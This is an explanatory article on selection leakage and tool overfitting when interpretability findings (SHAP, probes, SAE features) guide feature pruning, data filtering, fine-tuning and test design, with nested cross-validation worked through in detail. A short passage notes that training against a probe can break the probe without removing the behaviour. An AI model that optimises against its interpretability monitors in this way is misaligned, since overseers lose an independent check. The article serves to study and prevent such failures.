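# Selection leakage when interpretability findings guide how models are built and tested

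## How a finding about a model turns into selection leakage

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data, and developers often cannot tell from the finished model how it reaches an answer. Interpretability research tries to find out by estimating which inputs a prediction depended on, what information a model represents internally, or which training examples led to a particular behaviour. Developers can then act on the findings by deleting an input, dropping some training data, retraining the model or writing a new test.

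Acting on a finding can make later measurements unreliable in two ways. *Selection leakage* is bias in a reported result that arises because the data used to produce the result also helped choose what was tested. *Tool overfitting* is a change to a model that improves an interpretability tool's reading without improving the property the tool is meant to measure.

### One loop, step by step

Suppose a hospital team wants to predict which patients have high blood pressure. It has records on 2,000 people with thirty inputs each, trains a classifier on 1,600 of them and sets 400 aside. On the 400, the classifier has an AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) To improve the classifier, the team takes the patients among the 400 whom it got wrong and uses feature attribution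 to score how much each input contributed to each prediction. In many of the errors, the code of the clinic that took the blood sample contributed heavily, and nobody can think of a medical reason for that. The team deletes that input, retrains on the same 1,600 patients and scores the new classifier on the same 400. The AUC is now 0.83, which the team reports as the result on held-out patients.

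Although no algorithm trained on the 400 patients, 0.83 is probably still too high. The classifier's errors on those patients came partly from a real pattern and partly from chance in which patients were included. The clinic code might mislead the classifier everywhere, or it might have misled it only on a few unusual patients. Deleting the column helps with both kinds of error on these 400 patients, but only with the real pattern on anyone else. With a different 400, the attribution plots might well have highlighted a different column, and the team would have deleted that one instead.

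Some deletions carry no such risk. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning-based science, mentions a prominent paper on predicting hypertension whose model used antihypertensive drugs as an input. Anyone who knows what the drugs are for could remove that input before seeing any predictions, because the reason for removing it comes from medical knowledge rather than from the 400 patients' data.

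*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) uses the term "manual overfitting" for trying many kinds of model and keeping whichever does best on the test data. A researcher who does this is carrying out a learning process by hand, and that process has access to the test data even though the algorithm does not. Explanations plausibly make the process faster, because a test score gives the team one number per attempt, while attribution over 400 patients and 30 inputs gives 12,000.

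### Training, validation and test sets

The usual defence is to split the data three ways. The algorithm learns from the training set. The team uses the validation set, which many engineers call the development or "dev" set, to choose between options, and the test set to estimate how well the final choice performs. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) allows a team to score its system on the test set every week to track progress, but not to use that score for any decision, including whether to go back to the previous week's version.

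The hospital team called its 400 patients held-out data and used them as a validation set. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, put the point more strongly: data that researchers use to make decisions counts as training data, whether or not an algorithm ever fits it. Any such decision then needs further data to check it. (Nested cross-validation, which remakes every choice inside each training portion, is a way of getting that further data out of a small sample.)

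Ng also suggests splitting the validation set when developers inspect individual errors. With 5,000 examples and an error rate of 20%, he would put 500 in an "Eyeball" set, which should contain about 100 errors to read, and keep the other 4,500 in a "Blackbox" set that nobody looks at. Developers overfit the set they inspect faster, so if performance on the Eyeball set pulls ahead of performance on the Blackbox set, they have started to overfit the Eyeball set. Ng offers this as practical advice and reports no measurements of how much faster the overfitting happens. The split suits explanation-driven development well because the team can explore the Eyeball set freely and still test its changes on examples it hasn't inspected.

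### Four kinds of tool

**Feature attribution** gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) applies three attribution methods to medical images. The input gradient measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Integrated gradients add up those rates along a path from a blank image to the real one. Occlusion divides the image into a 15 × 15 grid, blanks one square at a time and records how much the output changes. SHAP, which is common for tabular data, averages the effect of adding an input over the different orders of adding the inputs.

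A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it.

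**Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features** also come from activations, but nobody has to name a property in advance. The autoencoder learns a large collection of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. People or other models then label each direction based on the texts where it is most active. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work, shows how to describe a training step with these features. Its example is a text that does basic arithmetic in pirate-speak. For each feature, Goodfire measures how far the training update points along that feature's direction, weighted by how active the feature is. By this measure, the update strengthens arithmetic, pirate talk and, less usefully, phrases beginning with "So".

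**Training-data attribution** scores each training example by how much it contributed to some behaviour of the trained model. In principle, one could measure this by deleting the example, retraining and seeing what changes. Doing that for every example in a large dataset would take far too much compute, so practical methods estimate the contribution, often by comparing the update an example would cause with the update that would strengthen the behaviour. The user has to specify the behaviour, usually by supplying examples of it, and the source of those examples matters a good deal.

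### The two failures, defined and separated

Let D be the data used to compute the reported score, and let c be what the team chose, such as a set of inputs or a trained model. Let Ŝ(c, D) be the score of c on D, and S(c) the score c would get on an unlimited supply of fresh cases of the same kind. Selection leakage is the average value of Ŝ(c, D) − S(c) that comes from letting c depend on D. If the team chooses c without using D, chance errors in the score cancel out on average and the leakage is zero. If the team uses D to choose c, it tends to pick options that score higher on D than they would on fresh cases. With two equally good options and independent measurement errors of standard deviation σ, reporting the higher score inflates the result by about 0.56σ on average. With ten options, the inflation is about 1.54σ.

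Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured a similar effect on 2,047 datasets. Picking the best of ten model configurations by test score, instead of picking one at random, raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average. Part of that gain is real, because the best-scoring configuration often is better than a random one. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain to noise at the typical dataset size of 1,900 rows, and about 10% at 10,000 rows. The 90% estimate is uncertain because it rests on an experiment in which reporting the best of ten random seeds added 0.045. In a second seed experiment in the same paper, the gain was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. Using 0.016 instead would put the noise share nearer 40%.

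To define tool overfitting, let R(m) be the tool's reading of a model m and P(m) the property people want to know about. If a developer changes m into m′ and R improves but P does not, the developer has overfitted to the tool. This definition does not depend on which data anyone used.

A fresh test set therefore removes selection leakage, because the new cases had no part in the choice, but only until someone uses them to make further choices. With tool overfitting, the problem is the fit between the model and the tool, so running the same tool on new cases can give the same inflated reading. New data helps there only if someone uses it to measure the property in a different way.

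Each failure also occurs alone. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) give an example of selection leakage that involves no interpretability tool. They generate 200 rows of random numbers with 10,000 columns and assign each row to one of two classes at random, so there is nothing to learn. They then use all 200 rows to select the 25 columns most closely related to the classes, and only afterwards split the rows into training and test sets. The classifier scores 0.76 on the test rows, but it would score about 0.5 on new random rows, which would reveal the leakage.

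Clean cases of tool overfitting are harder to find. Viviano and colleagues trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. One method, GradMask, penalised attribution outside the region that should matter. On the test images, the overlap between attribution and that region rose from 0.48 to 0.55, while AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.94. The team had tuned on separate validation images, so this is not selection leakage. It is also a weak example of tool overfitting, because this version of the data contained no misleading cue and so left little for the penalty to fix.

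In their pneumonia experiment, the camera angle was correlated with the diagnosis in the training images, and the correlation was reversed in the test images. An ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.20, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. GradMask improved the overlap from 0.10 to 0.17 and raised the AUC to 0.49. Another method, ActDiff, reached an AUC of 0.68, but its overlap fell to 0.08. A developer choosing by the attribution maps would have picked GradMask over ActDiff, even though ActDiff classified the test images better. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and the shifts between training and test data were large. On one of their other tasks, the maps and the AUC did improve together.

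### What selection leakage is not

Data leakage occurs when information that should be unavailable gets into a model or its evaluation, and it is common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reviews from 17 fields that together identified 329 affected papers. Roth puts a later version of the count at 648 papers in 30 fields, though both totals combine several different problems.

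Test items can turn up in the training data, so that the algorithm has already been fitted to cases it is tested on. A search for duplicate rows can find these items, but it would find nothing in the hospital example. Roth reports that copying test rows into training at a rate of 10% added roughly 0.013 to 0.026 AUC for models flexible enough to memorise them.

Preprocessing on all the data is another, and textbooks often warn about it. If a team rescales blood pressure readings using the average over all 2,000 patients, the 400 held-out patients have influenced the training inputs. But that average contains no information about which patients the classifier gets wrong, and Roth found an effect of at most 0.005 AUC across nine such conditions. The distinction between preprocessing leakage and selection leakage depends on whether the test labels were used. Yang and colleagues classify their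 random-number example as preprocessing leakage, but it is selection leakage by the definition here, because the test rows' labels helped to choose the columns. Roth's measurements all come from tabular data, mostly with independent rows, so the same ordering may not hold for images or text.

Selection leakage differs from ordinary overfitting of model weights. A model with 1% error on its training data and 11% on new data has overfitted, but the test set still measures its error correctly. Selection leakage makes the measurement itself wrong, though the model may be good.

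Software can catch some leakage. Yang and colleagues built a program that traces data through code, ran it on more than 100,000 public notebooks and found leakage in nearly 30% of them. But when someone deletes a column after reading an attribution plot, the deletion looks like any other in the code.

### Goodhart's law

People often explain both failures with Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Whether the law covers both depends on how broadly one reads it.

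*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The "regressional" kind, which comes from selection alone, is the same thing as selection leakage. If a measure M equals the goal G plus noise, picking the highest M selects for lucky noise as well as high G. When G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of an apparent advantage that is real equals the variance of G divided by the variance of M. If noise makes up half the variance in scores between candidate models, a model that scores 0.04 above average has an expected true advantage of 0.02.

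Tool overfitting belongs with the "causal" and "extremal" kinds. In causal cases, an intervention moves the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher alters the marks on an exam. In extremal cases, optimisation pushes the system into territory where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A probe that worked on yesterday's model can fail on today's for either reason. (The remaining "adversarial" kind needs a second agent with aims of its own.)

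An online reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the regressional kind does not feel like part of the original law, and that seems right. Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down under pressure. In selection leakage the regularity holds, since test scores still predict real performance as well as before, and the team has only used up one sample. The law in its narrow sense therefore covers tool overfitting, but it covers selection leakage only if we broaden it to include any selection on a noisy measure.

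How much harm selection can do depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. If it instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, then among the top values of the measure, higher values go with *worse* outcomes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and discrepancy are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have thin tails, and they give an example of over-optimisation when the discrepancy has a thick tail. The noise in an accuracy score on a decent-sized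 test set is close to normal, so selection leakage should mostly waste effort and inflate reported results, but the errors of a probe or an attribution map under heavy optimisation could have almost any distribution.

### Four decisions that feed findings back

Findings return to the model, or to its evaluation, through four main decisions.

| Decision | What the team chooses | What informs the choice | What it can contaminate |
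|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning inputs | Which columns or image regions the model may use | Feature attribution on inspected cases, often the errors | The score on those cases; later attribution maps, if the team prunes until they look sensible |
| Filtering data | Which training examples to drop or down-weight | Training-data attribution for a chosen behaviour, or a probe's score for each example | The score on whatever test prompts defined the behaviour; the same probe as a check on the result |
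| Fine-tuning on a probe | New weights for the model | The probe's score, and the labelled examples behind the probe | Later readings from that probe, and perhaps from similar tools |
| Designing evaluations | Which test cases to write, keep or weight | Features and weaknesses found in a particular model | Comparisons between that model and others; the claim that the test covers what matters |

Pruning inputs mainly risks selection leakage, and fine-tuning on a probe mainly risks tool overfitting. Filtering data risks selection leakage if the team judges the outcome with its original test prompts, and tool overfitting if it uses its original probe. Repeating any of these decisions against the same held-out data is adaptive reuse, and the bias can build up.

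Evaluation design differs from the other cases because the team is selecting the test itself. Suppose a team finds weaknesses in its current model and writes a test around them. The test will be unusually hard for that model, partly because of real weaknesses and partly by chance. The next version will then appear to have improved more than it has, even if nobody trained on the test.

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example, which goes much further than occasional decisions of this kind. In its essay, Goodfire concedes that simple ways of training against a probe break the probe without removing the behaviour, but says its modified methods have held up so far. It also calls the loss of an independent check "a real tension" and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another.

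### A hard case

A researcher finishes a model, scores it on the test set and then reads explanations of its test-set predictions. She publishes the score without changing the model. A year later, she starts a new project and leaves out a type of input because she remembers that it looked unreliable in those explanations. Has information from the test set leaked into the new project?

She settled on the model behind the published score before she looked at the explanations, so the test data seems to have played no part in selecting it. That is true only if she would have published the score whatever the explanations showed. If she would have fixed the model after seeing a problem, the test data did help determine what she published, even though she kept the model she already had. The definition depends on what she would have done, which no record of her actions can show. Committing in advance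 to report the score would settle the question.

Whether the new project has selection leakage depends on which data she tests it on. If the new test cases are independent of the old ones, there is none. Her hunch about the input is then ordinary prior knowledge, and if it came from a fluke, the new score will show the resulting loss in performance. If she reuses the old test set, or a public dataset that contains it, there is leakage even though a year has passed and the code is new. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises against looking closely at test data because this can feed assumptions into a model "consciously or unconsciously", and the same data cannot then test them.

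Sasse and colleagues use the term "dataset decay" for the same thing happening across a whole field, and they say their own work may be an example. For their demonstrations, they chose two kinds of model that earlier work had shown to predict behaviour well from brain scans in the same dataset. Those models beat the ones found by an automated search. The researchers suspect that the dataset's history explains this result, but say that testing this would require other datasets.

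## Pruning input features by explanation, and nested cross-validation

The simplest way to act on an explanation is to remove inputs. A team scores how much each input contributes, drops those that contribute little or look suspicious, and retrains. The resulting selection leakage is usually small for a table with thirty columns and thousands of rows, but with thousands of columns and a few dozen rows, it can make a classifier trained on pure noise look excellent.

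### Skill from noise

Suppose a dataset has n labelled rows and one input that is pure noise. The true correlation between the input and the label is zero, but the correlation measured in n rows varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 60 rows that is 0.13, so a single noise input rarely looks useful.

Now suppose there are p noise inputs. The scatter is roughly normal, so the chance that a given correlation exceeds t in size is roughly e^(−nt²/2), ignoring a factor that changes slowly with t. The expected number of inputs beyond t is p times that chance. The largest correlation will be near the value of t at which this number falls to one:

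p · e^(−nt²/2) = 1, so t = √(2 ln p / n).

With p = 10,000 and n = 60, ln p is 9.21 and t is 0.55. This is slightly too high because of the neglected factor, and exact tail areas give just under 0.5. In a real study, a correlation of 0.5 between a measurement and a disease would attract attention.

The formula depends on the logarithm of the number of inputs, but directly on the number of rows. For the hospital team in the earlier example, with 30 inputs and 400 held-out patients, it gives 0.13. Correlated inputs behave like a smaller number of independent ones, which lowers the figure further.

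Pruning usually keeps several inputs, and their chance correlations add up. With 10,000 noise inputs and 60 rows, the 20 inputs most strongly correlated with the class all have correlations of about 0.4 or more. If each casts an equally weighted vote for the class it favours, the combined vote classifies about 97% of those 60 rows correctly, but it would classify only 50% of new rows correctly.

Cross-validation does not expose the problem if it starts after the selection. In ten-fold cross-validation, the team divides the rows into ten parts (folds), trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until it has tested every row once. Training on 54 of the 60 rows would almost always find the same direction for each of the 20 inputs. The six rows left out tend to fit that direction, because the team also used them to select the inputs. The cross-validated accuracy would therefore also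 be close to 97%.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, present this situation as a teaching example with 60 rows, 30 in each class, and 10,000 noise variables. The flawed workflow ranks the variables once using all 60 labels, then cross-validates a linear classifier on the best ones. It gets 56 of 60 rows right, or 93.3%. The corrected workflow repeats the ranking inside each training portion and also chooses there whether to keep 10, 20 or 50 variables. It gets 31 right, or 51.7%. Baygin and colleagues wrote these counts by hand rather than fitting a classifier, so the counts illustrate the effect but are not evidence of its size. Yang and colleagues did run their random-number example, which had 200 rows and 10,000 columns and scored 0.76. For a table of that shape, the formula gives a largest chance correlation of about 0.3.

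Baygin and colleagues recommend checking a real pipeline by shuffling the labels and rerunning every step, including the selection of inputs. If the score stays well above chance, information about the held-out labels is probably leaking into the pipeline.

The standard reference for the mistake is Ambroise and McLachlan's *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (2002). Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, often in only a few dozen tissue samples, so the data have far more features than samples, which makes the mistake especially dangerous. Researchers have since made it with other kinds of data. Sasse and colleagues describe a study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality among young people from brain scans and was retracted because its feature selection was prone to leakage.

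### Where labels enter SHAP-based pruning

SHAP-based pruning replaces the correlation with a score taken from a trained model. It usually goes like this:

1. Train a model on all the inputs.
2. For each case j and input i, compute the SHAP value φᵢⱼ.
3. Average the absolute values over the N cases, Iᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ |φᵢⱼ|. Without the absolute values, an input that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half could score zero.
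4. Drop the input or inputs with the lowest scores.
5. Retrain on the rest, score the new model, and go back to step 2 until the score starts to fall.

Labels first enter the procedure at step 1. A trained model depends on every label it was fitted to, and so do its SHAP values. If the team trained the model on all the rows before splitting them, the ranking contains information about the held-out labels, even though nobody supplied a label to the SHAP calculation.

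Step 2 is safer than it looks. Ordinary SHAP values explain the model's output, so computing them for a held-out case requires the inputs of that case but not its label. There are two common exceptions. Some versions of SHAP explain the model's accuracy or loss instead of its output, which requires labels. And a team may explain only the cases that the model got wrong, as the hospital team did, which also requires labels because otherwise nobody could say which cases those were. (Explanations can also encode the label in their own right, a separate problem that belongs with the testing of internal features.)

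At step 5, the labels of the scored rows determine how many inputs stay. Plechta's *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores* is a clear example. She trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on three public datasets, using 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing. Her version of SHAP explained accuracy, but she computed it only on the training rows, so the test rows didn't affect the ranking of inputs. She then removed inputs step by step and, with no separate validation set, looked for "sweet spots" in accuracy on the test rows.

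On the first dataset, which covers machine failures, accuracy was 91.0% with all nine inputs, fell to 89.4% with seven, and peaked at 91.5% with two. Most of the accuracies for this dataset differ by multiples of about half a percentage point, which would fit a test set of roughly 190 machines. If so, going from nine inputs to two meant that only one more machine was classified correctly. On the third dataset, which covers bankruptcies, accuracy stayed between 96.3% and 97.0% as the number of inputs fell from 95 to one.

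Plechta's broader conclusion, that a model can lose many inputs without losing much accuracy, doesn't depend on those small peaks. On the second dataset, accuracy was 95.8% with 16 inputs and 95.7% with four, and training with four took about a quarter of the time. The leakage affects the claim that pruning sometimes *improves* accuracy, which relies on the highest of several noisy test scores. Choosing the number of inputs on a validation set would have prevented this leakage.

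### How large the bias is on real data

The best measurements come from radiomics, a field that extracts hundreds or thousands of numerical features from medical images and tries to predict a diagnosis or outcome from them. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, collected ten public radiomics datasets. He combined seven methods of selecting features with six kinds of classifier and a baseline that always predicted the majority class, and he kept between 1 and 32 features. He ran each combination twice with ten-fold cross-validation, once selecting features on the whole dataset beforehand and once selecting them separately inside each training portion. For each dataset, he then compared the best AUC under the two schemes. Six of the ten datasets show the range:

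| Images | Patients | Features | Best AUC, selection on all data | Best AUC, selection inside folds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 183 | 1,004 | 0.770 | 0.621 | 0.149 |
| Prostate MRI, first set | 100 | 7,105 | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.146 |
| Brain tumour MRI | 51 | 396 | 0.972 | 0.865 | 0.107 |
| Thyroid ultrasound | 768 | 940 | 0.698 | 0.631 | 0.067 |
| Lung PET | 262 | 117 | 0.687 | 0.646 | 0.041 |
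| Prostate MRI, second set | 260 | 264 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.020 |

The difference was positive on all ten datasets, though on two of them, including the lung PET images, it was small enough to be due to chance. It tended to be larger where there were fewer patients per feature (a correlation of −0.72), which is consistent with the formula for chance correlations. On the first prostate dataset, selecting features beforehand produced a perfect classifier, whereas the original publication of those data reported an AUC of 0.88.

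SHAP was not among the seven methods. The closest in form was recursive feature elimination, which trains a classifier, drops the features with the smallest weights and trains again. It had less bias on average than the others, but with a random forest it still inflated the AUC on the first prostate dataset by 0.07. Pruning by a model's own scores may therefore leak less than other kinds of selection, but these results don't justify relying on that.

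In a summary of the study, Demircioğlu estimates that 10–15% of radiomics studies that use only cross-validation make this mistake, but he doesn't explain how he got that figure. Radiomics is also close to a worst case. On more ordinary tabular data with many features per row, Roth found that the average effect for feature selection was 0.018 AUC.

Even the scores in the "inside folds" column are too high, because under both schemes Demircioğlu picked the best of many combinations using the same folds that supplied the score. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of selecting features too early, not the effect of picking the best combination. Nested cross-validation is meant to address both effects.

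### Selection without labels

Selecting features before cross-validation can bias the cross-validated error in either direction, even if the selection never uses the labels. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) show this in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*. A leading textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, treats such selection as harmless, with the example of keeping the 1,000 inputs that vary most across all the rows, but that advice is wrong in general.

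This happens because held-out rows that took part in the selection no longer resemble new rows. In the textbook's example, followed by a linear regression, a held-out row with an extreme value for some input makes that input more likely to be kept. The held-out rows therefore have slightly more extreme values than new rows would on the kept inputs, and slightly less extreme ones on the dropped inputs.

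This has two opposite effects on the measured error. The regression's weights are never exactly right, and an error in a weight adds more to the prediction error when the input is extreme, so the held-out error comes out too high. But if some of the dropped inputs did affect the outcome, leaving them out adds less to the prediction error when their values are mild, which makes the held-out error too low. Which effect is larger depends on the data, the model and the sizes of the training and validation sets, and Moscovich and Rosset argue that there is no useful general upper limit on the bias.

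The practice is common. Moscovich and Rosset reviewed a year and a half of *Science* and found 20 papers that used cross-validation to assess predictions. Seven of them had processed the whole dataset first, for example by rescaling inputs or removing rare categories. How much this matters in practice is less clear. Moscovich and Rosset call for more research on this, and Roth, in the measurements mentioned earlier, found that preprocessing had an effect of at most 0.005 AUC.

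The result applies to pruning when a team trains a model on some rows and ranks inputs by their SHAP values on held-out rows. The ranking doesn't use the held-out labels, so the large bias from the radiomics study shouldn't appear, but the score is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Computing the SHAP values on the training rows instead takes no extra work and removes this possible source of bias.

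### Nested cross-validation with the explanation inside

Nested cross-validation uses two loops. The inner loop makes the choices, and the outer loop tests the result on rows that had no part in them. When explanations guide the pruning, the team has to compute them again in every training portion. Suppose there are five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate feature sets, defined as the top 5 inputs by SHAP score, the top 10, and so on up to the top 100. For each outer fold, the team does the following:

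1. Set the outer fold aside and divide the remaining rows into five inner folds.
2. For each inner fold, train a model with all inputs on the other four inner folds and compute its SHAP scores on those same rows. Rank the inputs, train one model on each of the 20 candidate sets, and score all 20 on the inner fold.
3. Average the five scores for each size of set, and choose the best size.
4. Train a model with all inputs on everything outside the outer fold, compute its SHAP scores there, keep the chosen number of inputs, and retrain.
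5. Use that model once to predict the rows in the outer fold.

After the fifth outer fold, every row has one prediction from a model built without it. The team computes the reported score from those predictions and uses the inner scores only for selection.

The 20 candidates have to be rules, such as "keep the top 40 features", which the team applies separately to each training portion to get a feature list. If the team instead drew up 20 fixed lists from SHAP scores on the whole dataset, the nested loops would test lists that already contained information from every outer fold.

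Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits as Kₒ(Kᵢ|Λ| + 1), where Kₒ and Kᵢ are the numbers of outer and inner folds and |Λ| is the number of candidates. Here that is 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505. The models fitted only to be explained add one fit for each of the 25 inner training portions and one for each of the five outer ones, bringing the total to 535. By the same count, ordinary five-fold cross-validation with the same 20 candidates would need 107 fits, including the final model. The difference is trivial for a random forest on a few hundred patients, but 535 fits are infeasible for a model that takes a week to train, and the practical alternative is a single split into training, validation and test sets.

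Varma and Simon argued in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (2006) that the second loop is worth having even if the team already ranks inputs inside each fold, because choosing the best settings and reporting their score from the same folds is itself a form of selection. Demircioğlu measured the resulting bias on 32 datasets in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* (2026). He split each dataset in half, ran different kinds of cross-validation on one half, with all feature selection inside the folds, and checked the results on the other half.

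The configuration that won under ordinary five-fold cross-validation had an average AUC of 0.754 there, but 0.662 on the other half of the data. Across the variants tested, ordinary cross-validation overstated the AUC by 0.06 to 0.13. Nested cross-validation estimated an AUC of 0.662, which matched the models' later score.

The case against nesting is that it often makes no difference. An earlier study by Wainer and Cawley called it overzealous for most practical purposes. Demircioğlu confirmed this on 110 of the earlier study's datasets, which have many rows and few inputs, finding that ordinary cross-validation inflated the AUC by only 0.008. Those datasets were also easier, with an average AUC of 0.89 against about 0.66 for radiomics. When some options are clearly better than others, noise has less effect on which one is chosen. A team running an automatic search can probably skip the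 outer loop if it has thirty inputs and 2,000 patients, but not if it has 1,000 inputs and 180 patients.

The inflation in the 32 datasets depended on the number of patients but showed no clear relation to the number of features, which seems at odds with the 2021 study. This is probably because the two studies measured inflation from selecting different things. When a team selects features on all the data, each additional feature is another chance for one to look predictive by luck. If the team selects features inside the folds, the inflation comes from choosing among configurations instead, and Demircioğlu tried the same list of configurations on every dataset.

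### What the estimate refers to

The five outer folds test five different models, which may use different sets of inputs. The nested score therefore estimates how well the whole procedure of training, explaining, ranking, choosing how many inputs to keep and retraining works on a dataset of about this size, rather than how well any particular list of inputs works.

To get a model to use, the team runs the procedure once more on all the rows. Nobody has tested that final model directly, so the team uses the nested score as an estimate of its performance. The team could instead keep the five outer models and average their predictions. In Demircioğlu's experiments, averaging did slightly better on the other half of the data (an AUC of 0.67 to 0.68, against 0.66 to 0.67 for a single refitted model). But a team that prunes to get a short, readable list of inputs may not want five overlapping lists.

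The lists can differ a good deal, even though any two outer training portions in a five-fold design share three-quarters of their rows. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can use either, and a few rows can determine which gets the higher SHAP score. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, studied this with artificial data in which they knew the six relevant inputs. They drew 100 random resamples from each dataset and kept the six inputs with the highest average absolute SHAP values from each resample.

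SHAP scored 0.73 for stability on one dataset of 20,000 rows and 0.69 on another with twice as many cases in the smaller class, on a scale where 1 means the same selection every time. It rarely found exactly the right six inputs on either dataset. The models still had an average AUC of 1.0, so accurate prediction doesn't show that the selected inputs are the right ones. SAGE, a related method that divides the model's overall performance among the inputs, scored 0.81 on the second dataset and found the right six most of the time. Wallsberger and colleagues used only four artificial datasets, and results on real data could be better or worse.

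Disagreement between folds shows how unstable the list is, so a team should report how often each input survives. It should not then retrain on only the inputs that survived in all five folds and report a new score from the same folds. The five lists together depend on every row, so this "consensus" list brings back the original leakage.

### Splitting by patient or site

So far we have assumed that the rows are independent, but medical data often contain several rows per patient, such as repeated scans, both eyes, or many short stretches of one brain recording. If some of a patient's rows are in the training portion and others are in the test fold, a model can do well by recognising the patient. Relatives cause a milder version of the problem. Sasse and colleagues point to a widely used collection of brain scans that includes twins and siblings. Predictions on it look better if families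 are split across folds.

Repeated rows also make chance correlations larger. Baygin and colleagues give a standard approximation for the effective number of rows, N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of rows, m is the number of rows per patient and ρ is the correlation between rows from the same patient. With 600 rows from 30 people and ρ = 0.6, the effective number is about 48. If a patient's rows all have the same label, the effective number should replace N in the formula for the largest chance correlation, which then rises from 0.12 to 0.41 for 64 noise inputs. An input that merely identifies patients can then look like a strong predictor, and a SHAP ranking will put it near the top because the model does use it.

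The remedy is to keep all of a patient's data in the same fold, in both the inner and outer loops. If only the outer folds do this, the final score is still valid, but the inner loop will tend to select inputs that help to recognise individual patients, and the resulting model will be worse than it could have been.

Whether to split by patient or by a larger unit depends on where people will use the model. In the hospital example, folds that mix patients from all the clinics can't show whether removing the clinic code helps at a clinic outside the training data. To test that, the team has to hold out entire clinics. But the number of clinics then limits the evidence, so with three clinics there are only three tests, however many patients each clinic has.

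### When a person reads the explanations

Nested cross-validation requires the team to make every choice from scratch in each training portion. A computer can do this because it carries nothing over from one portion to the next. The hospital team's decision to delete the clinic code was different because it depended on people's judgement of the attribution plots.

Someone would have to read 30 fresh sets of explanations to include that judgement in the five-by-five design above, one for each of the 25 inner training portions and one for each of the five outer ones. By the second outer fold, the reader would already have studied explanations of the rows set aside for testing. A reader who has noticed the clinic code once will look for it in every later set. Shuffling the labels fails for the same reason, since it requires many reruns by someone who doesn't know that the labels are random.

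Baygin and colleagues rule out any manual inspection of outer folds that changes the pipeline, but allow it in the training portions if the team documents it. This rule is correct but incomplete. In nested cross-validation, every row is in an outer fold at some point, so a person who has explored the whole dataset has already broken the rule.

It's hard to say how much bias this adds, because the experiments described above all used automatic selection. A human reader might cause less bias, because medical knowledge rules out many of the flukes that an algorithm would accept. But a human can also think of a plausible explanation for a fluke, and considers options that nobody has listed.

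Sasse and colleagues hold that a team can and should define in advance how it will make each data-driven decision. The hospital team might write its judgement down as a rule: "Remove any input among the ten highest SHAP scores that is not on the list of medically plausible inputs." A computer can apply that rule in all 30 training portions. But the rule covers only problems the team thought of beforehand, and people read explanations largely to find problems they hadn't thought of. If the doctors can already say which inputs are implausible, the team could delete those at the start and would hardly need the explanations. The team also has to write the rule before looking at the data, because a rule written after seeing the clinic code in a plot only restates the original decision more formally.

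A looser version is to fix the list of permitted options and let people choose freely among them. If each option's apparent advantage over the original model contains normally distributed chance error with standard deviation σ, then choosing among m options by any method inflates the result by at most σ√(2 ln m) on average. If the hospital team had allowed itself to delete at most one of its 30 inputs, it would have had 31 options and a limit of 2.6σ. With a σ of 0.005 AUC, that limit is 0.013, compared with the 0.02 improvement that the team reported. A team that adds an option after reading the plots can no longer use this limit.

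A language model with fixed written instructions could also do the reading, since it can start afresh in each portion and is more flexible than a simple rule. However, it must not have been trained on the test records, and Baygin and colleagues warn that the training data of large pretrained models may include records that a later study uses for testing.

**Each outer fold can have its own analyst**, who sees only the rows outside that fold and doesn't talk to the other analysts. Each analyst will remember explanations from one inner fold to the next, which may lead to poorer choices but can't bias the outer score. This approach keeps the full benefit of human judgement, but it is expensive because the design above needs five qualified people. If the dataset is public and well known, they may all have read about it already. The result also estimates how well such analysts do on average from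 only five of them, and someone else may build the final model.

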